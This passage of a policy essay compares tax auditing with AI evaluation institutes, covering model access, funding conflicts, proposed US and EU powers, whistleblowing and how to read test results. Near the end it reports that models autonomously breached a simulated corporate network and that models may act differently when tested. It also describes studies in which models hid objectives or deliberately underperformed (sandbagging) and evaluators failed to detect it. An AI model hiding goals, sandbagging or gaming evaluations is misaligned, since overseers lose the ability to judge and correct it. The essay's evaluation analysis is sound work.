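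Britain has chosen a less risky use for such money. AISI's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control. By early 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support it. This is less risky because the grants do not pay the people who test OpenAI's models. But AISI's managers run a programme that would shrink if OpenAI withdrew, and researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise a sponsor.

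Philanthropies have no AI models that need to pass a test, although some have ties to people who do. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a large funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Like the resident advisers that aid agencies sent to tax offices, these specialists bring skills that the government lacks, and they may also bring their funder's view of which risks matter most.

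| Donor | What it gives | Why it may want a strong examiner | Why it may want a weaker or friendlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF or World Bank | Loans and advice | A government with more revenue can repay | Little direct reason |
| Government that lends tax auditors | Visiting experts | The host will need less aid | Its own multinationals may face the audits |
| British government | AISI's tools and expertise | Other countries can share the work | It wants AI investment and good relations with developers |
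| Philanthropy | Grants and fellowships | It wants fewer accidents | Its donors may own shares in a developer |
| AI developer | Grants, computing and model access | The examiner finds flaws before criminals do | The examiner may delay or embarrass it |

The analogy with tax mostly fails here, because aid donors were not the taxpayers under audit. A government that lends an auditor to Egypt may lose some revenue if one of its own companies has to pay more tax there, but it does not owe that tax itself. TIWB's use of industry specialists is closer to the developers' conflict of interest, because the specialists may have worked for the company under audit. TIWB had sent out seven by 2020, and its review called for reference checks and close management of the risk.

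The most valuable thing a developer can give an institute is access to its unreleased models. An institute without legal powers has to accept that gift, but it has more choice about money. Congress could let a NIST Foundation pool donations to pay for student fellowships and general research, require donors to give several years' funding in advance, and bar the foundation from paying anyone who tests models. If a developer then stopped giving, CAISI might lose some fellows but would keep the people who examine that company's next release.

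## Can examiners rely on cooperation, or must they be able to compel?

The law requires companies to open their books to tax offices, so tax offices don't depend on companies volunteering access. But no tax office can audit everyone, and most tax is paid without an audit or a threat. AI evaluation institutes hope for similar cooperation from developers. Whether they can expect it depends on why taxpayers cooperate.

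### Why people pay when audits are rare

The IRS audits well under 1% of individual tax returns. Suppose a taxpayer has a 2% chance of getting caught and would then owe the tax plus a penalty of 75%, the American rate for civil fraud. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, evading $1 of tax brings an average gain of

0.98 × $1 − 0.02 × $0.75 = $0.965,

or about 97 cents. If the chance of detection is 95%, the same calculation gives an average loss of about 66 cents. The taxpayer breaks even at 57%. Harsher penalties could not make up for rare audits, because at a 2% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 49 times the tax.

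In a 2011 paper, Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested whether people in Denmark pay their taxes because they are honest. The tax agency picked more than 40,000 people at random, audited half of them thoroughly and did not audit the rest. Taxpayers had failed to declare only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the agency, but about 42% of the income that nobody else had reported.

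The agency then sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. They declared more of the income that only they knew about, but the income they declared from sources that third parties report hardly changed, because they had already declared almost all of it. Danes are unusually willing to pay tax, so if honesty were enough, they should have declared both kinds of income in full. The true gap in evasion between the two may be even wider, since auditors miss some cash payments.

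Dina Pomeranz found a similar pattern among firms in Chile. In an experiment she published in 2015, the tax authority warned roughly 100,000 randomly chosen firms that it was watching them. The firms paid more VAT, but mainly on sales to consumers. VAT on sales to other businesses changed less, apparently because the buyers' invoices already discouraged sellers from evading the tax. Businesses need invoices to deduct the VAT on their purchases, while consumers have no use for them.

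In the other experiment, the authority told a random half of 5,600 suspected evaders that it would audit them. The suppliers of the firms it told started paying more tax. A firm that expects an audit wants proper invoices for its purchases, and a supplier that has issued invoices has to declare the sales.

The IRS estimates for 2014 to 2016 show how closely misreporting follows the information the agency gets from others.

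| What the IRS gets from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax deducted in advance | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Partial reports | Capital gains, partnership profits | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Small business profits, rents | 55% |

These figures alone do not prove that information makes people honest, because people who run small businesses may differ from wage earners. The Danish and Chilean experiments make it less likely that such differences explain the figures.

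Employers, as third parties, have a selfish reason to report wages truthfully, since wages reduce their own taxable profit. But a small employer can still pay in cash and share the saving with the worker. In a 2016 paper, Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argued that large firms can't do this safely because too many people would know. If each employee who knows about a fraud has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody talks is about 10% when ten people know and 95% when 300 know.

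Firms also adapt to what the tax office can see. In a 2017 study, Paul Carrillo, Pomeranz and Monica Singhal followed firms in Ecuador that the tax authority had told their declared sales were lower than other records showed. Firms that corrected their returns declared higher sales, but raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar. Nobody else reported the firms' costs to the authority, so it collected almost no extra tax.

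### The powers behind the information

The duty to file is the simplest of several legal powers that support this flow of information. A taxpayer has to make a signed statement, so saying nothing is an offence, and a false statement gives the tax office a claim to disprove. By contrast, an AI developer can tell AISI nothing about a new model without breaking any British law.

If a return looks wrong, the tax office can demand the records behind it. The IRS does this by sending a summons to the taxpayer or anyone else who holds relevant documents. Under a 1964 Supreme Court decision, the agency must show that it has a legitimate purpose and that the records are relevant, but it does not need evidence of wrongdoing first. An examiner often cannot find that evidence without seeing the records.

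With a court's approval, the IRS can demand records about people it cannot name. In 2008 it used this power to demand that the Swiss bank UBS identify Americans with hidden accounts. In 2009 UBS paid $780 million to settle criminal charges and agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. The IRS knew what to ask for largely because Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, had described how the bank recruited its clients. Birkenfeld went to prison for his part in the scheme, and the IRS later paid him a $104 million reward.

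Penalties make it costly to resist. The American penalty is usually 20% of the unpaid tax for carelessness and 75% for fraud, and serious cases can lead to prison. In most tax disputes the taxpayer also has to show that the tax office's figure is wrong, so a firm that hides its records weakens its own case.

In return, the tax office promises secrecy. Congress tightened the American rules in 1976, after President Nixon tried to use tax files against his opponents. An official who deliberately leaks a return can go to prison for up to five years. Secrecy makes firms less afraid to explain their business, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the office has been too soft on them.

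### When large companies volunteer

From about 2005, several tax administrations tried cooperative compliance, a friendlier approach to large companies. A company discloses difficult tax questions early, and the tax office answers quickly and audits it less.

The Netherlands began what it called horizontal monitoring in 2005 with 20 very large companies. Each signed a short agreement with the tax administration. If a company planned to move a patent abroad, for instance, it would describe the plan before filing its return, and the officials would say how they thought the law applied. The company also needed internal controls that could catch its own mistakes. The agreement did not change the tax law, and either side could end it.

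A committee led by the tax scholar Leo Stevens reviewed the Dutch approach in 2012. The committee supported the idea but could not tell whether companies had become more compliant or whether the administration had saved any work, because the administration had not collected the necessary data.

The American version, the Compliance Assurance Process, also began in 2005, with 17 companies. IRS staff and the company try to settle every important question before the company files its tax return. Companies liked the certainty. But in 2013, separate reviews by the Treasury's inspector general for tax and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the IRS did not know whether the benefits justified the cost. The GAO also found no plan for using any staff time the programme saved to audit other firms.

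Even good data would be hard to interpret, because companies choose whether to join. Paul Beck and Petro Lisowsky found in 2014 that companies with moderate reserves for disputed tax were more likely to join the American programme than those with small or large reserves. A company with little in dispute gains little from early answers, and a company with a very aggressive tax plan may not want to reveal it. A voluntary scheme can therefore work well for its members but miss the companies that most need an audit.

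Britain's experience shows that cooperation can damage trust even when the results are defensible. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax office, had given its largest taxpayers their own relationship managers and tried to settle old disputes. In 2010 it settled with Vodafone over a Luxembourg subsidiary for £1.25 billion. The magazine Private Eye put the true bill at up to £6 billion, a figure HMRC rejected. The same year, HMRC settled with Goldman Sachs over national insurance on bonuses paid through an offshore company, and waived up to £20 million in interest.

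Osita Mba, an HMRC lawyer, reported the Goldman settlement to parliament and the National Audit Office (NAO). MPs on the Public Accounts Committee accused HMRC of having too cosy a relationship with large companies. HMRC could not answer in detail because of taxpayer secrecy, so the public heard mostly from the critics.

The NAO then asked Andrew Park, a retired High Court judge, to examine five large settlements with full access to the files. Its 2012 report, which did not name the companies, concluded that all five settlements were reasonable and that the overall result was good for the public finances. It criticised the procedure because in some cases HMRC had not followed its own rules for approving a settlement, and the people who negotiated a deal had also helped to approve it. In 2013 a judge ruled that the Goldman settlement was lawful, though "not a glorious episode" in HMRC's history.

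HMRC responded by appointing a commissioner who handles no taxpayer's case and helps decide whether the largest settlements should go ahead. AISI could use a similar reviewer, because AISI often finds a flaw, discusses it with the developer and accepts a fix, and much of this has to stay secret. A retired judge or scientist with security clearance could read a sample of cases each year and publish, without naming developers, whether AISI had accepted fixes too easily.

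HMRC and the Dutch and American tax offices could all go back to ordinary audits if a company stopped cooperating. Companies knew this when they volunteered, so their cooperation did not rest on goodwill alone. AISI has no comparable fallback if an AI company stops cooperating.

### Seventeen days without early access

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and a senior official told Politico that it also made the request "because they're American companies."

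Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The administration gave way in October, and developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

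The 17 days run from Politico's story to the Telegraph's, so AISI probably went without some models for longer. The interruption was short, but a developer can test and release a model in that time. AISI had spent three years earning the developers' trust, but it lost access because a foreign government intervened, which its arrangements did not cover. It regained access because a minister persuaded that government to change its mind, and neither account of the reversal mentions a written commitment.

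A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic would then have had to choose between the White House's request and the British market, and it might well have delayed the British release. In that case, American customers would have had the model and AISI still would not have seen it. A legal power is more useful against a developer that simply prefers not to share.

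Tax offices have a partial answer to this problem. HMRC can't normally search a parent company's files in California, but under a tax treaty it can request them from the IRS, which has agreed in advance to help. Britain and the United States could make a similar agreement for AI. American agencies would get access to American models first and AISI would get access within a fixed number of days, so the two governments would not have to bargain over each release. AISI and CAISI already have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer, but it did not stop the White House in September.

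The British government has been reluctant to turn AISI into a regulator. When asked in October 2025 about giving it binding powers, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). A year later, according to Butcher, Narayan was preparing to say in a speech that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

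### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has had the powers that AISI lacks since 2 August 2026, when it began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must provide access, including to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

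A developer that refuses access or supplies false information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the evasion model, the penalty f is no longer zero. But 3% of annual turnover is only about eleven days' sales, so the fine alone may not persuade a developer to answer honestly if it thinks doing so would delay a model by two months. Losing the European market would cost far more, so the power to withdraw a model from that market is probably the stronger deterrent.

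These powers also apply late in a model's life, because the AI Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission mostly has to wait until then to compel a developer, while AISI, which cannot compel anyone, has often seen models before release. A model that a developer uses only internally, perhaps to build the next one, may never be subject to the Commission's powers.

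The Commission therefore still needs cooperation to find flaws early, and it is better placed than AISI to get it. As with cooperative compliance in tax, a developer that knows the Commission can examine its model in October has a reason to discuss the safeguards in August.

### Three bills in Congress

American testing relies on voluntary agreements. By May, CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

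Still, "voluntary" means something different when the government can block a product, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos and Fable. By August the administration was also approving which organisations could get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House described this as voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. The president's Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, and it has since told them to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer that missed the deadline would risk the administration's displeasure rather than a fine set by law.

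Informal pressure can work quickly, and it worked on Anthropic in September. But a developer under informal pressure cannot know in advance what it has to do, or appeal to a court when officials treat a rival better. The danger, as Taliercio argues about tax agencies, is that firms hide more when they fear arbitrary demands. A statute would limit the government as well as the developers.

All three bills before Congress in early December would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

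| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Developers need approval before release | No |
| Covers models used only inside the company | Yes, evaluators test them before use | Approval applies to release | The July version required reports on risks from internal use |
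| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe it as a floor, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses an immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would depend on the developer, or on luck, to learn that it was dangerous.

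The size of the penalties matters too. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A developer with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a single violation would be less than 1% of its daily sales, and it might treat that as a fee.

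A right to test before release also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on an earlier proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Suppose CAISI can finish 10 evaluations a year and developers release 20 models. Half would be released untested, and a developer could improve its chances by answering questions slowly. In tax, the remedy for such delay is to suspend the deadline, as the IRS did with a summons in its audit of Microsoft. CAISI's deadline could likewise start only when the developer has handed over everything CAISI asked for.

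Some states already require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of California's law, which came first. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Tax systems in which firms calculate their own bills work similarly, but the tax office checks those bills largely against information from others. A state that can compare a developer's report only with the developer's earlier reports will mostly catch contradictions between them.

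Developers are trying to influence these laws, as Microsoft's allies did when Congress restricted the IRS's methods. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. His article is an opinion piece, but it illustrates how a company can cooperate with examiners and still oppose giving them powers.

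### Evaluators inside the company

Government staff placed inside a developer could learn more than outside testers, who see the model that the developer has prepared for testing. Resident staff could also see how engineers use a model that nobody plans to release, ask why a training run stopped early, or read a test report before a manager edits it.

Peter Wills, a legal scholar, makes the broader case for supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Ordinary regulators write rules for a whole industry, while supervisors follow particular firms, gather private information from them and have discretion to instruct them as the supervisors learn more. Supervision suits an industry for which nobody can write good detailed rules in advance. But it gives officials a lot of power over individual firms, so Wills reserves it for risks that lighter methods, such as legal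 liability, cannot handle.

The Federal Reserve was supervising Silicon Valley Bank when the bank collapsed in March 2023. The Fed's own review found that its supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, but had been too slow to force changes. The supervisors needed to act on what they already knew, and more information would not have helped much.

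Resident staff may also come to see things as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has had inspectors living near American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, moves them after at most seven years. The federal regulator of national banks began moving some of its examiners out of the largest banks' offices in 2014 because it worried about their independence. The British excise rotated its officers for the same reason in the eighteenth century. AI evaluators would need to move more often than nuclear inspectors, perhaps every year or two, because there are few developers and an examiner's next job offer may come from the company being examined.

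The cost would be modest for the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. Eight evaluators at each would make a staff of 40, which would cost $14 million a year at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per technical employee. But that is almost as much as CAISI's whole funding for fiscal 2026, about $15 million including that year's share of its loan.

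The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use private examiners instead. The best evidence on private examiners comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, the regulator assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

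Private AI examiners could therefore be reliable if the government chose and paid them, but many would be unreliable if developers did. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required the largest developers to hire their own verifiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the bill also required the GAO to report each year on whether the auditors were still independent. Those reports would help Congress notice a loss of independence, but Gujarat's approach would remove much of its cause.

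### Who could report on an AI developer?

Examiners with legal powers still have to know where to look. Tax examiners learn this mostly from people other than the taxpayer. The current proposals for AI rely heavily on developers reporting their own incidents, which is comparable to the bottom row of the American misreporting table, where third parties report little or none of the income.

Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to banks. A developer that rents 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours, and the cloud company has a record of this because it bills the developer. If the developer splits the work equally among three cloud companies, each sees only 72 million chip-hours, but a government that collected reports from all three could add them up. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign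 customers who trained large models.

Such reports would show that someone had trained a large model, but not what the model could do. Cloud companies are also less neutral than banks. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could report on that training. And if governments monitored only the size of training runs, developers could shift effort to other ways of improving their models, much as firms in Ecuador raised their reported costs.

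Victims and customers know things that a developer might not want to disclose. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company has its own records of the attack. In October, Britain was preparing to use this source. According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported that Narayan would tighten the requirement for critical infrastructure firms to report AI-related security breaches. A government could match those reports against the developers' own, as a tax office matches invoices, and an examiner could start by asking about any breach that appears in only one set.

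But victims report after the harm, and they may not know that an AI model caused it. Customers also see only released models. A bank that uses a model to answer letters will notice that the model invents account numbers, but probably not that it can design a virus, because the bank has no reason to ask.

Insurers have a financial reason to look earlier. An insurer that would have to pay for a model's damage wants to see test results before it sets a price, and it could refuse to cover a developer with weak safeguards. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen that incentive by making developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. But insurers need data on past losses to price a risk, and there is no useful record of AI catastrophes. In 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, and an insurer that has excluded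 the risk has no reason to investigate it. The largest developers could also pay for many accidents themselves, and no policy would cover one that killed millions of people.

That leaves the developers' own staff, who know the most. Several seem to have spoken up in 2026. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups cited multiple whistleblower accounts and the summer's incidents, and argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow (ARI 2026).

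Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's reasoning about large firms applies here only if many employees know about a problem. A developer can limit knowledge of a dangerous test result to ten people, often for good security reasons. On the earlier figures, this reduces the chance that someone speaks out from 95% to 10%. Those ten may also own shares worth millions of dollars, which would lose value if the news got out.

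The IRS deals with a similar problem by paying informants 15 to 30% of what it collects in large cases. An AI evaluation institute collects no revenue, so a reward would have to come from fines or from its own budget. Protection from dismissal costs less, and California's law already gives it to some employees who report serious dangers. An institute would still need both someone who could understand a tip and a legal way to follow it up. Birkenfeld's information became valuable because the IRS could take it to a court and demand the bank's records. If an engineer at a frontier developer told AISI about a hidden test result, AISI could only ask the company whether it was true.

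## How can anyone tell whether the institute is working?

A tip-off would alert AISI that it had missed something, but examiners usually don't find out. A tax auditor who overlooks a hidden bank account closes the file, and an AI tester who overlooks a dangerous ability writes a reassuring report. Tax offices have spent decades trying to measure their own performance. Their best-known measure, the revenue they collect, is useful but also misleading.

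### What revenue figures are good for

A tax office can compare what it spends with the revenue it brings in. William Boning, Nathaniel Hendren and colleagues published the most detailed American estimates in 2025, using the IRS's internal cost records and its audits of returns for 2010 to 2014. On average, each dollar spent on audits brought in $2.17, while each dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top 0.1% by income brought in $6.30.

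Using audits of randomly chosen people, the researchers then found that people paid more tax for years after an audit. This later revenue was at least three times what the audit itself raised. An extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners yielded more than $12 in immediate and later revenue combined, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

Such figures change budget debates, though they don't always decide them. In February 2024 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that taking back $20 billion of the IRS's funding would reduce revenue by $44 billion, adding $24 billion to the deficit. Congress took back about that much a few weeks later, but the estimate made it hard to claim that the cut saved money.

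When revenue becomes a target, auditors give most of their attention to firms that already comply. An auditor who has to raise a fixed sum by June will go first to a firm with tidy books, whose accountant will concede a few small points to end the audit. Finding an unregistered trader takes longer and may bring in nothing.

An office can also raise its figures by paying refunds late. Suppose it collects 100 billion in VAT and owes exporters 30 billion in refunds. If it pays only 25 billion before the year ends, it reports net revenue of 75 billion instead of 70 billion, even though taxpayers are no more compliant. South Africa's tax ombud found in 2017 that SARS, then under Tom Moyane, had unduly delayed refunds. In October 2018, while Moyane was suspended, the Treasury cut its forecast of that year's VAT receipts by about R20 billion, partly to clear the backlog. In China, local officials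 facing a shortfall have collected the following year's tax early. In good years, they have delayed collection to keep their next target from rising.

The United States went to the other extreme. After Senate hearings in 1997 about abusive tax collectors, Congress barred the IRS from judging its employees by how much they collected. The same law made it harder to seize property, and seizures fell from about 10,000 in fiscal 1997 to 161 two years later. Some of the earlier seizures were surely unjustified, but a drop of more than 98% very likely means that the IRS stopped making many justified ones too.

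### Estimating what auditors miss

The tax gap, the difference between the tax legally owed and the tax paid, is a better measure in principle, because an office cannot shrink it by holding back refunds. But it includes tax on income that nobody has found, so statisticians have to estimate it.

Tax agencies start with random audits to estimate the tax gap, which is the tax owed but not paid on time. Officials choose returns for ordinary audits because they look suspicious, so the errors in them are a poor guide to errors in other returns. In many years the IRS has therefore audited more than 10,000 individual returns chosen at random. It estimated the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, about 15% of the tax owed.

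Even a thorough auditor misses things. In its older estimates, the IRS assumed that for every dollar of hidden income its auditors found without third-party reporting, they missed another $2.28. Around 1990, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a more refined correction, called detection-controlled estimation, which compares examiners with one another.

Suppose three examiners each audit a large batch of similar returns. The first finds an average of $1,000 of hidden income per return, the second $500 and the third $250. Since the returns are alike, the differences must come from the examiners. If the first finds everything, the true average is $1,000. The three together find an average of $583, so the agency should multiply its findings by 1.7. In practice returns differ, and the statistical model adjusts for that.

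The comparison cannot measure the income that even the best examiner misses. If the first examiner finds only four fifths of the hidden income, the true average is $1,250 and the multiplier rises to 2.1. In 2021, John Guyton, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues compared random audits with what the IRS had learned about offshore accounts from other sources, and found that the audits had hardly ever detected such accounts. They estimated that the top 1% of earners fail to report 21% of their income, and that random audits miss more than a quarter of that unreported income because the evasion is too sophisticated.

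Tax gap estimates are also slow to appear. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in 2022, too late to judge the people who ran the agency in those years. The compliance rate has stayed within a few points of 85% for decades, despite large changes in the number of audits, so it is a poor measure of any one manager's performance.

### Grading how the office works

TADAT, the standard assessment of tax administrations, avoids these problems by grading mostly practices. Since 2019 it has used 32 indicators in nine areas, including how accurate the taxpayer register is, how many people file on time and how quickly the office settles disputes. Assessors visit for a few weeks and ask for evidence, and an office that cannot produce it gets a D, the lowest grade.

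A new head can use the grades to decide what to fix first, and a recession doesn't lower them much. The IMF's 2025 study of administrative strength, which used a similar list of practices, found that better practices raise revenue on average.

A tax office can earn a good grade for its risk-based audit plan while its auditors lose every dispute with a mining company. SARS did well in the 2014 review that used TADAT's standards, and within a year its new commissioner was dismantling the units that had earned those grades. The assessors had graded the agency correctly, but they had no indicator for how easily one person could ruin it.

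Someone could draw up a similar list for AI evaluation institutes. It might cover whether testers record every setting, whether a second team repeats important tests, and whether the institute checks that its simulations work before using them. AISI has already written down some good practice. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes its technical guidance on gaps in how frontier models are trained and evaluated. A checklist would expose carelessness, but an institute could follow it carefully and still run tests too weak to find anything.

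### What a clean result means

A tax office can find out whether it is claiming too much tax or too little. Taxpayers who are overcharged can appeal, and a court may rule against the office. Nobody appeals an undercharge, but random audits of thousands of returns show roughly how often it happens.

An AI evaluation institute can't measure its success by revenue collected, court rulings or results across a large sample. If it warns that a model is dangerous, the developer strengthens the safeguards and no harm follows, nobody can prove that harm would have occurred without the warning. If it finds no danger and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe or the public may have been lucky. Only a few developers release frontier models, so there are never thousands of similar cases to compare.

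A model that passes a test may still be dangerous. Suppose that before testing, experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help an amateur make a virus, and that the test detects this ability 60% of the time when it exists. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and the test would catch 60 of them. The other 40 would pass, along with the 900 that lack it. The chance that a model that passes has the ability is therefore 40 in 940, or about 4%.

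In general, if the initial chance is p and the catch rate is c, the chance that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

The remaining chance is 1% if the catch rate is 90%, but 8% if the catch rate is 20%, which is hardly better than not testing at all. Without knowing the catch rate, nobody can tell how reassuring the clean result is, however carefully the testers worked.

The answer also depends on the starting estimate. If experts think a more capable model has a 50% chance of having the ability, a clean result on the same test, with its 60% catch rate, lowers that chance to 29%. A clean result can therefore become less reassuring from one year to the next, even if the test hasn't changed.

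A positive result is much easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. But AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A company's account books, by contrast, don't change when an auditor reads them.

### Zero Energy

AISI's biggest result of late 2026 was positive but still needed a long list of qualifications. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model attacks on its own. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike some of AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find.

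AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator. AISI gave it that goal and no further guidance.

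| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Without that detail, a reader might wonder whether AISI had left out a failure.

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The five-hour figure made headlines, including that of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but the typical run took almost three times as long. Other coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

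AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. A real attack from outside has at least two stages, getting in and then moving around. A model that gets in 30% of the time and always succeeds afterwards will succeed in 30% of full attacks. Because of the error, Zero Energy mostly measured the second stage, and the models' chance of getting in could be almost anything. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

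The other conditions don't all point the same way.

| Condition in the test | Effect on a real attack, compared with the test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Harder with the public version |
| No security team was watching | Harder against a company that has one |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Harder where it is on |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Harder against an up-to-date network |
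| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No person was steering the model, and its budget was limited | Easier for an attacker with skill or money |
| The models had no internet access | Easier for an attacker who can look things up |

For these reasons, the result doesn't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a real company, but it does show that the model, without safeguards, can invent and carry out a new attack on a fairly well-defended network. AISI says this supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its top cyber risk rating.

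Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78%, at the 95% confidence level. But all 12 runs took place on one network. AISI would learn more about Zero Energy by running the test 100 more times, but it would learn little about other companies' networks, just as a tax office learns little about other shopkeepers by auditing one shopkeeper 12 times.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than it looks. AISI accepts that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Even if Sol failed all 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%. A criminal also doesn't need a reliable model. If an attack works 5% of the time and nobody notices the failures, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

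Few reports on AI models allow this kind of analysis. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions stop being true. AISI's findings would need such a limit because the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

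### Planting faults on purpose

An institute can measure what share of faults it catches by having someone else hide some for its staff to find. Airports test their screeners this way. In 2015, American undercover teams got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that could not have been calculated from the number of items confiscated.

AI researchers have begun to do the same. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data. This suggests the catch rate depends heavily on what a developer lets testers see.

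AISI has tried this on itself, with less encouraging results. In a December 2025 study, Jordan Taylor and colleagues at AISI and other organisations had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. AISI deserves some trust for publishing this about its own methods, but the finding is also a reason to be careful when its tests find no problems.

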